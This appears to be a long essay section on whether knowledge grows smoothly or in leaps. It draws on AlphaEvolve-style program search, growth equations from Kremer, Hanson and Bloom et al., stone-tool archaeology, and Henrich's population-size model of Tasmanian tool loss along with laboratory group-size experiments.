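Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works much like one of these contests, with a language model in place of the entrants. A user supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. The system shows the model some of the better programs so far, with their scores, and the model writes changes. The system then runs and scores each new version and keeps the good ones for later rounds. It maintains several separate lines of programs, which limits the loss of variety seen in the contests.

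AlphaEvolve's variation is partly guided. The model has learned from a great deal of human code what a sensible change looks like, and it can see which earlier versions did well. That guidance came from people's own trial and error, as Campbell's followers say a person's foresight does. But the model can't reliably tell which of its proposals will work, so AlphaEvolve has to select among them by score. Selection can produce a gain even when the changes make programs worse on average. Suppose a program scores 100 and the model writes ten new versions, of which nine score 95 and one scores 104. The new versions average 4.1 points below the original, but the best is 8.1 points above that average, so keeping only the best gives a net gain of 4 points.

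DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

The number of proposals such a system needs is a rough measure of how well it can predict results. DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, used millions of proposals from a language model, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands. ShinkaEvolve, released by Sakana AI later in 2025, needed about 150 to set a record for packing circles into a square. The problems differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that program search has become somewhat less blind. The improvement could come from better models or from better choices about which programs to build on. Shared arenas, in which many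 AI agents build on one another's scored entries, resemble the contests even more closely.

### Foresight and the pace of progress

Suppose a workshop makes 100 attempts a year to improve a product, and every success is worth the same. If its engineers can predict results well enough for 90 percent of attempts to succeed, it will have about 90 successes a year, usually give or take three. If only 5 percent succeed, it will have about five, give or take two. Yearly progress therefore typically varies from the average by about 3 percent in the first case and more than 40 percent in the second. As a share of the average, this variation is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), where *n* is the number of attempts and *p* is the chance that each succeeds.

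By the same formula, a blind search can progress smoothly if it makes enough attempts. With 10,000 attempts a year and a 5 percent success rate, the workshop would have about 500 successes, give or take 22, so its progress would vary by only about 4 percent. This is why natural selection can change a species gradually even though mutations don't arise because they are useful. A language model that can write thousands of programs overnight has the same advantage when a computer can score them.

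Unequal gains weaken that advantage. If successes in AI research were distributed like those in the programming contests, a hundred successes would include about six leaps, which would make up roughly 40 percent of the progress. Another hundred might include four leaps or eight, and a single very large one could outweigh the rest. The contest scores stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, although entrants kept submitting small improvements.

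Foresight can also produce a sudden jump. A physicist who knew the two factors behind the wheel's speed could have set the weights close to their best positions on the first try, making the progress that took a chain of students 25 tries. Foresight gives steady gains when people can see the next improvement but not the whole route, as is usual for engineers working on something as complicated as an aircraft or a computer chip.

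AI research contains both kinds of search. When software has a clear score, researchers can make a huge number of attempts to improve it that each take few resources, so progress there should be fairly smooth even when most attempts fail. A new idea about how to train the largest models may get only a few full-sized trials a year, so progress on such ideas will be irregular unless small trials predict the results of large ones, as they did for some aspects of GPT-4.

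## Has human knowledge accumulated smoothly, ever faster, or in leaps?

Scores in the programming contests stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped, within a week. Researchers have to look much further back to learn whether human knowledge as a whole has grown the same way. Stone tools provide the longest record, about 3.3 million years, and estimates of population and economic output cover the more recent part of that period.

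### When accumulation began

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date when toolmakers began to depend on knowledge from earlier generations. They measured a tool's complexity by the number of steps needed to make it. To estimate how complex a tool can get without cumulative culture, they counted the steps in tools that other primates use, in the work of people with no experience of shaping stone, and in experiments that broke off flakes at random. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), these baselines ranged from one to six steps.

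ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million* reports a sample of 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, which is small for such a long period. Until 1.8 million years ago, the sequences had two to four steps. From then until about 600,000 years ago, the longest had seven, barely above the baseline, and after that the longest had 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps before Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

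Paige's doctoral thesis two years before, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), had concluded that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture much earlier, by about 2 million years ago. It compared 1,197 assemblages, or groups of artifacts found together, with primate tools and random flaking. The later study also compared them with tools made by human beginners, which probably explains part of the gap, since a beginner with a modern brain sets a higher baseline than random flaking. Other estimates also depend on the test used. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues that the first stone tools do not show that anyone was passing on know-how. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began to make tools such as stone-tipped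 spears, which a learner could hardly master just by watching.

All these dates come from stone tools, and Paige and Perreault acknowledge that earlier ancestors may have had complex social or foraging customs that left no trace, so Henrich's date of well over a million years ago could still be right.

The increase after 600,000 years ago was rapid only compared with what came before. If the longest sequence had grown evenly from seven steps to 18, it would have gained one step about every 55,000 years, or some 2,000 generations. The increase may also be partly an effect of sampling. Paige's thesis cites the large number of sites from the past million years as one reason to doubt any precise date for a speed-up. If one site in 20 held an unusually complex tool, archaeologists who dug ten sites from a period would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one, and those who dug 60 would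 have a 95 percent chance. A period with more surviving sites would look more advanced even if its people were no more skilled.

Other evidence points to a drawn-out beginning. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates systematic bone toolmaking to 1.5 million years ago, definite use of fire to 780,000 years ago, and wooden structures and spears to at least 400,000 years ago. It describes the changes from one stone industry to the next as gradual and overlapping. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, asked what kind of teaching people would have needed to keep each of 103 Paleolithic practices going. They conclude that people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and some speech, by 600,000 years ago, but that the tipping point for modern language came between 200,000 and 100,000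 years ago. If they are right, the ability to accumulate culture came in parts, only one of which dates to 600,000 years ago.

### Small gains in communication

A slow improvement in the ability to pass on knowledge could still have had an abrupt effect. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, culture took off only when copying was very accurate, but accuracy stayed fixed within each run. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) looks more closely at what happens near such a threshold.

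In their model, a chain of learners tries to estimate the rates of three outcomes, which are 70, 20 and 10 percent. Each learner sees one outcome, updates a belief and passes it to the next learner through a channel that can carry a limited number of bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so seven bits can distinguish 128 messages and ten bits can distinguish 1,024. They compared the accuracy of beliefs after 20 generations.

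With a very narrow channel, learners did worse than with no message at all. A learner who starts with no opinion and then sees the first outcome estimates its rate at 50 percent. With almost no capacity, the channel delivers a vague message, with some confidence, that all three outcomes are about equally common. A learner who believes this and then sees the first outcome raises the estimate only to about 38 percent, which is further from the truth.

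Extra capacity began to help at around five bits, and somewhere above seven bits the chain overtook a lone learner. Chains with between 7.5 and ten bits often improved for a few generations and then stopped, because some of the intermediate beliefs they needed to reach a better one were rarely passed on intact. Above ten bits, they did almost as well as chains with perfect communication. Performance rose smoothly with capacity, but so steeply in the middle of the range that a fraction of a bit could determine whether knowledge kept growing. When learners chose successful teachers, they needed somewhat less capacity.

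This is good evidence that a large gap between humans and other apes does not require a large difference in their abilities. How sudden the change would look depends on how fast communication improves. If it improved by a tenth of a bit every 10,000 years, a population would take 200,000 years to go from seven bits to nine. The same two-bit gain within a year would look like a leap. The learners in this model are all estimating the same three numbers, so they eventually run out of things to learn, and the model cannot show whether growth would speed up afterwards.

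Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, doubt that better transmission came first, because natural selection cannot favor skill at copying until there is something worth copying. They suggest that our ancestors first became more creative as individuals, and that this produced enough knowledge to make copying worthwhile. Muthukrishna and colleagues found the same obstacle in their simulation.

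### How fast culture changes

Pope's estimate that culture evolves about 100,000 times faster than genes relied on guesses about how much brains learn. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, instead used measurements of physical objects, comparing 573 rates of change in features such as the width of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the length of houses with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals.

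The rates are hard to measure fairly because they depend on the interval over which one measures them. If potters make their pots' walls 10 percent thicker over one century and reverse the change over the next, someone who compares the start and end of that period will see no change. Longer intervals hide more of these reversals. In Perreault's data, the typical cultural rate is about four times as fast when measured over a century as over a thousand years. Since archaeologists can date recent objects more closely, they tend to measure recent change over shorter intervals. Perreault concludes that this explains at least part of the apparent speed-up in the archaeological record.

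Culture still changed faster than biology when both were measured over the same interval. Over one year, a typical artifact changed by 2.2 percent and a typical animal trait by about 1.4 percent. Over a thousand years, the artifact changed by 42 percent and the trait by 6 percent. On the scale Perreault used, culture changed about 1.5 times as fast as biology over a year and nearly six times as fast over a thousand years.

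These ratios are far below Pope's, but they measure something different. The width of an arrowhead is a poor guide to how much its maker knew, and a society can learn to smelt iron without changing the size of anything it makes. Perreault also left out cases where the style changed so quickly that archaeologists could not tell whether the old inhabitants had changed it or newcomers had replaced them, so his figures probably understate the fastest cultural change. Even so, they show that people who hand down a craft do not usually change it at anything like 100,000 times the speed of genetic evolution. If culture can change that fast, it changed far more slowly in most traditional societies.

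### An equation for accumulation

Some measures of culture have grown exponentially, including the numbers of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries in historical records. Enquist and colleagues argue that copying alone cannot produce such growth, since even perfect copying only preserves what is already known. People must also create new things, and the number they create must rise with the number already known. A society that invents ten things in each generation and forgets 5 percent of what it knows will level off at 200 things, where it loses ten per generation. If every 100 things known also lead to eight new ones each generation, the total keeps growing, eventually by about 3 percent a generation.

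Economists use a more general equation for the growth of knowledge:

dA/dt = δ *N*^λ *A*^φ

*A* is the stock of knowledge, *N* is the number of innovators, and dA/dt is the rate at which they add to the stock. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if doubling the number of innovators doubles the rate of discovery, and lower if some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects that rate. It is positive if earlier discoveries help with later ones and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries.

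Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, the share by which knowledge grows each year:

growth rate = δ *N*^λ *A*^(φ−1)

When φ is below 1, the last exponent is negative, so with a constant number of innovators the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates. With φ at 0.5, for example, the growth rate halves each time knowledge quadruples. If φ is exactly 1, a constant number of innovators produces a constant growth rate, so knowledge grows exponentially.

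The number of innovators may depend on knowledge, however. Better farming feeds more people, and some of them will improve farming further. If *N* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate varies as *A*^(λ+φ−1). With λ at 1 and φ still at 0.5, the exponent is 0.5, so the growth rate doubles when knowledge quadruples. The feedback through population turns a slowdown into an acceleration, even though new knowledge is no easier to find than before.

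When λ + φ is greater than 1, this equation produces hyperbolic growth. If both exponents are 1, the growth rate is proportional to knowledge, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250. Ten doublings take about 1,998 years, and all later doublings fit into the remaining two, because the total converges to 2,000 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so something in the equation has to change before then. Usually, the number of innovators stops increasing along with knowledge.

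### Population and output

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer tested whether larger populations produce more ideas and so advance technology faster. He assumed that before modern times, population rose until people were living near subsistence, so its size reflected how well their technology could feed them. If more people produce more ideas, population should then grow faster the larger it gets. Kremer found that this roughly held from a million years ago until the twentieth century.

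The doubling times below are averages, calculated from the population estimates that Kremer used.

| Period | World population | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 300,000 BC | 125,000 to 1 million | about 233,000 years |
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 5 million to 170 million | about 980 years |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 million to 265 million | about 1,560 years |
| 1800 to 1960 | 900 million to 3 billion | about 92 years |

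Over the whole period the acceleration is enormous, but it is not steady. Population grew more slowly in the first millennium AD than in the five thousand years before it. Since the 1960s, the population growth rate has fallen by more than half because people in richer countries have fewer children, while technology has kept improving. Kremer's model allows for this fall. Growing knowledge therefore no longer increases population as it once did, although computing power could restore a similar feedback for AI systems. Other evidence supports the feedback for earlier times. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* reports that population expanded in most of the farming societies it reviews after they took up or intensified agriculture.

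Robin Hanson sees a few distinct eras in similar data. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, though a simpler version of the fit gives about 15 years for industry. Output grew more than a hundred times faster in each new era than in the last. In each of the two completed eras, it went through eight or nine doublings, growing by a factor of a few hundred, before the next era took over. Hanson suggested, with little confidence, that another era might begin within a century and have a doubling time measured in days. If the doubling time fell from 6.3 years by the same factors as before, it would be between nine and 16 days.

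Hanson expects AI to improve in many small steps, and he also expects such a change. These expectations are consistent if many small improvements start a new kind of growth that then feeds on itself, which is how he explained the origin of human culture.

Both studies use weak data. Population estimates for 300,000 BC rest on assumptions about how many hunter-gatherers a given area could support. Hanson's output series is not independent of Kremer's data, because the economist Bradford De Long built it from Kremer's population figures and estimates of income per head for the distant past. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argues that the figures from before the modern era are too poor to distinguish smooth hyperbolic growth from a few abrupt changes.

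Archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population. With this method, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) found that populations grew by about 0.04 percent a year for most of the past 12,000 years, doubling about every 1,700 years. Societies that were taking up farming grew no faster than those that kept foraging. This is hard to reconcile with an agricultural revolution that sped up growth a hundredfold, though the number of remains also depends on how well they were preserved.

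Knowledge is even harder to measure. *Complexity and technological evolution* looked for data that could test the common belief that technology becomes more complex over time, and found none that met its criteria. Kremer and Hanson used population and output because they had no closer measure of *A*. The acceleration of the last few centuries is well documented, but it is much less certain that a single law produced it and has operated since the Stone Age.

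### Leaps and losses

Knowledge can grow over the long run through sudden gains and losses. *Evolution in leaps* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2015) uses a simulation to explain why archaeologists find long periods without change, then bursts, and sometimes the loss of whole sets of skills. In the simulation, people occasionally make a lucky leap, such as inventing the first fishing net. A leap makes other tools useful, such as weights to sink the net, which people soon invent. People can also combine the new tool with older ones to make something new.

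In one of the researchers' settings, with a population of 100, a lucky leap happens about once every five steps of the simulation. Each leap makes room for about ten related tools, and one in five combinations of two leaps is useful. The average numbers below assume that nothing is ever lost.

| | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky leaps | 20 | 200 |
| Related tools | 210 | 2,100 |
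| Combinations | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total | 270 | 6,300 |

Ten times as many steps produce 23 times as many tools, because each new leap has more old ones to combine with. A leap adds about 15 tools at step 100 and more than 50 at step 1,000, but the gain shrinks from about 6 percent of the total to less than 1 percent. The same history therefore has ever larger jumps in the number of tools but ever smoother growth in percentage terms. AI Impacts' method, which compares each jump with the earlier trend, would tend to find fewer discontinuities later on. Kolodny and colleagues also found that a stretch that looks stepwise up close can look smooth over the whole run.

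Losses matter too. If people forget how to make nets, they also lose net weights. When the climate changes, a population can lose most of the tools suited to the old climate, and small populations suffer more. In one simulation, people whose environment rarely changed developed specialized tools and lost a large part of their toolkit when a change came. People who faced frequent changes had more general tools and lost less. But such losses may have been rarer than one would expect from small, scattered groups. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined dated African sites of the Oldowan, the early stone industry that began about 2.9 million years ago, and found no gap long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make stone tools.

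In a simulation with constant rates of invention and loss, the number of tools usually settles at a level where gains and losses balance. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, added rare inventions that change this level. Better farming raises it by supporting more people, and writing raises it by making knowledge harder to forget. In their equations, halving the rate of loss doubles the number of lucky leaps a society can retain. Such an invention can therefore set off a burst of new tools that, thousands of years later, looks as if people had suddenly become cleverer. Kolodny and colleagues conclude that archaeologists may be wrong to treat the appearance of modern human behavior as evidence of a biological change.

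Unlimited technological growth seems difficult to sustain. In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, Winters and Charbonneau (2025) represented a society's technology and its needs as two strings of ones and zeros. The better the strings match, the more resources the society has for further change. Longer strings raise both the possible gain and the possible loss from a mismatch. With 200-digit strings and a 90 percent match, the society gains 180 units of resources and loses 20. With a 50 percent match, it gains 100 and loses 100, leaving nothing for further change. Most of the simulated societies eventually ran out of resources. Growth continued only in the rare cases where needs kept expanding and technology kept up with them. Some randomness helped, because a society that only improved the match had no reason to take on new problems.

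The simulations show that the same ordinary process can produce bursts, stalls and steady growth. They do not show which of these happened, because the researchers chose the rates. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues, 2022) also explains steady growth and bursts with a single account, so an archaeologist who finds a burst cannot infer much about its cause.

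### Learning takes longer and ideas get harder to find

Accumulated knowledge may also slow its own growth, because each generation has to learn what the last one knew before it can add anything. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) models people with a fixed amount of effort per lifetime. If a person has 1,000 units and copying each skill takes five, copying 200 skills leaves nothing for invention, and knowledge stops growing. A larger population helps only up to this limit, because it doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

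Mesoudi cites signs that something like this is happening. The age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to produce a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000. The age at which Nobel laureates received their doctorates also rose by about four years over the century, so they probably spent the extra time in training. British master's students in mathematics learn almost nothing discovered after about 1900.

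The limit is not fixed, since some inventions make learning or inventing easier. Arabic numerals are easier to use than Roman ones, and printing made books easier to get. When Mesoudi let the effort needed to learn and invent fall as knowledge grew, the simulated society improved slowly, then very rapidly, and then leveled off once that effort reached a minimum he had set. A forecaster who saw only the rapid part could easily mistake it for hyperbolic growth. People can also specialize and rely on others for what they don't know, which the model leaves out.

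*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides the growth rate of a useful quantity, such as chip density, by the number of researchers working to raise it, adjusted for their pay. The number of researchers needed to keep chip density doubling every two years rose 18-fold from the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, yet productivity grew no faster. By this measure, output per researcher fell by a factor of about 41. To keep the economy growing at a constant rate, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years.

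With λ set to 1 in the growth equation, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy implies that φ is about −2, while Kremer's simplest model sets φ to 1. The difference is large, because with φ at −2 knowledge would not accumulate faster even if the number of innovators rose in proportion to it. The estimates may differ because discoveries were easier in the past. They may also measure different things, since Kremer inferred technology from the number of people it could feed, and Bloom and colleagues inferred it from output per worker.

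The estimate for chips, about 0.8, shows that measured research productivity depends heavily on the unit. Each researcher now contributes a smaller percentage improvement than in the 1970s but adds far more transistors, because chips already hold so many. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because steady economic growth means a constant percentage increase each year. Measured by the number of transistors added, researchers have not become less productive.

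### What each view can claim

The first view, that culture explains the human leap and AI need not repeat it, fits the long beginning best. Our ancestors took more than two and a half million years to go from the first simple stone tools to elaborate ones, and the stone industries overlapped. The simulations by Kolodny and colleagues show how bursts can happen without any change in the brain. Perreault's figures support this view less, because they give culture a much smaller advantage over genes than Pope's argument assumes. Feedback between population and knowledge helps explain why culture sped up so late, but AI systems that add to human knowledge may create a similar feedback.

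Those who expect AI to repeat the leap can point to the steep part of the curve in the model by Prystawski and colleagues, and to inventions such as writing that raise the amount of knowledge a society can keep. An AI that remembered its discoveries reliably would be a comparable invention. If the data are sound, Hanson's eras also support them, since twice in human history growth seems to have become about a hundred times faster. But the archaeological record does not show that the first change was quick. Archaeologists can seldom date a site from that time to within a thousand years, so a transition that took one century would look much like one that took ten.

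The growth equation is the most useful result for those who expect a society of learners, because it explains growth partly by the number of innovators. It also shows what could go wrong. Mesoudi's limit comes from the length of a human life and would matter less to AI systems, but Bloom and colleagues measured total research effort, so their finding applies to any population of researchers that has to work through the same problems. More learners would still make more discoveries, but whether growth would speed up depends on φ. Estimates of φ range from about 1 to about −2.

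## Does a larger population accumulate more?

The growth equation in the last section assumes that more innovators make more discoveries. Anthropologists have asked whether this holds in small societies, where people might lose skills if their numbers fall. In the model they debate most, from *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004), a population needs a minimum size to keep a difficult skill, and each doubling beyond that size adds the same amount to the rate of improvement.

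### The best of N teachers

In each generation of the model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, such as the best net maker. Most end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The most common result falls short of the teacher's skill by α (alpha), which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. A second parameter, β (beta), describes how widely the results spread.

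The Price equation splits the change in mean skill into the gain from selective copying and the loss in transmission. The best of *N* people is better than the average person by β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average learner then falls short of that best person by α − 0.577β, slightly less than α, because the few lucky results pull the average up. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

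change in mean skill = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

A larger population helps because it provides a better teacher, much as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village even if the averages are the same. Skill neither rises nor falls when the two terms cancel, which happens at a critical population size:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

*N*\* is about 83 people if α is five times β, 616 if it is seven times β, and 4,550 if it is nine times β. A wider spread of results lowers the threshold, because selective copying helps only when people's results differ.

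The table follows a skill with α at 7 and β at 1.

| Learners | Change in mean skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 |
| 616 | 0 |
| 1,232 | +0.69 |
| 2,464 | +1.39 |
| 1 million | +7.39 |
| 2 million | +8.09 |

Each doubling of the number of learners adds β ln 2, or 0.69 in this case, to the pace. Just above the threshold, going from 1,232 learners to 2,464 doubles the pace. Going from one million to two million raises it by only about 9 percent.

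### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometers to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

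Some of the difference looks like loss. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the Tasmanian record by about 3,500 years ago, shortly after fish bones did, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Yet their stone tools became finer over the same period.

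The model can produce this mixture. Henrich illustrates the isolation with a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000. By the formula, 4,000 learners can sustain skills with a ratio of α to β of up to 8.9, and 1,000 can sustain a ratio of up to 7.5. Skills with ratios between 7.5 and 8.9 would begin to decline, while easier ones would keep improving, though more slowly.

Some archaeologists have argued instead that fishing and warm clothing stopped being worth the effort in Tasmania's climate. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is colder and had similar food. People there fished with nets, sewed robes and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with the mainland. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact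 with anyone else and tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools in a comparison of 23 foraging groups.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the evidence that the Tasmanians lost skills. They agree that the Tasmanians definitely stopped making only one kind of artifact, the bone point, which was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Afterwards Tasmanians still wove baskets, pierced shells for necklaces and built bark canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude. If the hardest skills decline first, the bone point should have outlasted all of these. It is also uncertain whether the Tasmanians ever fished, since one archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered.

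Henrich's paper contains a partial answer. Wear on similar tools suggests that people used some of them to make warm clothing, so bone points may have gone out of use when the clothing did. But the evidence that Tasmanians once made such clothing is indirect. The finding that an isolated population had far fewer tools than its neighbors remains well supported. Henrich allows that the Tasmanians may never have developed some of the missing tools, which would also fit the model, because a population below *N*\* can neither build up nor keep a difficult skill.

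### Who counts as part of the population?

One island cannot settle the question, so researchers have compared many societies. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compares ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. Kline and Boyd chose islands because earlier tests had used mainland peoples, whose contact with neighbors nobody had measured. They counted tools for fishing and gathering seafood and scored each by its number of working parts. A stick for prying clams loose scored one and a crab trap with a baited lever scored 16, according to the science writer Matt Ridley.

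The islands with small populations had fewer and simpler tools. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tools, and Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13. A population 250 times as large had about five and a half times as many kinds, or roughly seven more for each doubling of population. Ten societies are a small sample, and Hawaii was much larger than the rest, but the gain is clearly far less than proportional.

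Farmers and herders show a similar pattern. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools among 40 such groups and 39 percent of the variation in their complexity. Mark Collard, who led that study, also helped write the 2016 critique by Vaesen and colleagues, which found no such consistent pattern across the wider evidence. The critique identified eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival cause, such as environmental risk or how often people moved camp. Only two supported an effect of population, and four of the other six linked complexity to risk alone. This is the critique's strongest evidence, because most of the negative results concern hunter-gatherers, whose prehistory the model is supposed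 to explain.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that those studies had measured the wrong population. In the model, *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, which can be far larger than a local group. One data set treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although they intermarried and held communal rituals together. It also separated the Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California, who shared a shell currency. Expecting toolkits there to track the local headcount would be like expecting residents of a larger American city to own more kinds of tools than those of a smaller one.

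The population figures were also doubtful. For 15 Californian groups, Henrich and colleagues compared the figures used in most of the negative studies with those in another census, and the two sources agreed on only one group. One put the North Foothills Yokuts at 360 people and the other at 3,900. Random errors of this kind hide real relationships. If errors made up half the variation in recorded population sizes, a study would on average find only half the true effect.

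These objections weaken the negative studies but do not make them evidence for the theory. If researchers can explain any failed prediction by contacts that nobody measured, the theory becomes hard to test. Some small groups are also difficult to explain through contact. Two Inuit groups in Greenland made complex implements although each had only a few hundred people in touch with one another. By the formula, 300 learners can sustain a skill with a ratio of up to 6.3, so the model is consistent with these groups if their crafts had ratios no higher than that. Researchers have seldom measured the ratio for real crafts, but a 2015 study estimated α and β for women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Henrich and colleagues report that these estimates made loss plausible if the teachers were not skilled enough, and that Tongans had once lost the technique and reconstructed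 it from a museum specimen.

### Do people copy the best?

Henrich's model assumes that every learner finds and copies the most skilled person in the population. Vaesen and colleagues simulated other copying rules. When learners copied only their parents, or whatever most people did, population size did not affect skill. When they copied people at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Many studies of small-scale societies report that people learn mostly from their parents, so Vaesen and colleagues consider the model's central assumption unjustified.

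Henrich had considered this in 2004 by letting learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the pace of change by *p* and leaves the threshold the same. If people copied the best person only a tenth of the time, skill would improve a tenth as fast, but a population of 83 could still maintain a skill with a ratio of five.

That result depends on the assumption in Henrich's equation that people who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If parents' skills were as hard to copy as the best maker's, the gain from selective copying would shrink to *p*β ln *N* while the loss stayed the same. With *p* at one half and the same spread of results, the threshold for a ratio of five would rise from 83 people to about 7,000. The effect of parental learning therefore depends on its accuracy, which the debate has mostly ignored.

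Henrich and colleagues make a stronger case when they describe how people learn. In their account, children first learn from their parents and later switch to someone else if that person is noticeably better. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from their parents, but boys learned to hunt elephants from great hunters. A larger population makes it more likely that a learner will meet someone worth switching to. Some learning of this kind is enough for a population effect, even if learners don't copy the best person alive.

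The structure of the skill matters too. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) simulated skills whose parts depend on one another, so that changing one part can make the others work worse. As the parts became more interdependent, large populations tended to lose their advantage unless learners could identify the single best person. Henrich and colleagues object that copying errors in this simulation were so large that learners often ended up with a practically random design, which would remove the benefit of a good teacher in any population.

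### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers control who learns from whom. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a computer game, reported by Derex and colleagues in 2013, that 366 male students played in groups of two, four, eight or 16. In each of 15 rounds, players drew either an arrowhead, which was easy but earned little, or a fishing net, which was harder but earned more. They could learn from successful members of their group. Larger groups were less likely to abandon the net.

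Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that a group of 16 has many more chances than a pair to include someone who can still make nets. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, accepted this principle but did the calculation differently, estimating that a player alone would have had an 80 percent chance of ending with the arrowhead. If players had been independent, the chance that every member ended with it would be 0.8², or 64 percent, for a pair and 0.8¹⁶, or about 3 percent, for a group of 16.

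| Group size | Groups that ended with arrowheads only | Number expected if players were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 5 of 12 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2 of 12 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 1 of 12 | 0.3 |

The observed numbers are close to the expected ones. Larger groups kept the net mainly because they had more members who might keep it. Individual players did slightly better in larger groups, but the difference is not statistically significant. This supports Henrich's idea that large numbers protect a skill, but it gives no evidence that a larger group makes each member much more capable.

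A 2014 experiment led by Muthukrishna, described in the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, used chains in which each learner could study either one person from the previous generation or five. Over ten generations, performance on an image-editing task improved with five teachers but not with one. In a second test, which began with trained experts in knot tying, the skill declined in both kinds of chain, but more quickly with one teacher. Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, in which 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles, also found that larger groups did better.

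The clearest contrary result comes from *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019). In the study, 543 students made paper planes, and the researchers measured how far the planes flew. In most conditions, the students worked in chains of eight generations, and each saw the planes of one, two or four people from the generation before. Others worked alone and made eight planes in a row. The researchers gave everyone the same average time to look at each plane, because in an earlier experiment people who were shown more planes had less time to look at each one.

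Larger groups started with an advantage, because the best of four first attempts flew farther than a typical single attempt, but they did not build on it. Between the first and last generations, average flight distance increased by 1.21 meters in chains with one teacher and 0.22 meters in chains with two, but fell by 0.23 meters in chains with four. People working alone gained 1.38 meters, though they had much more practice.

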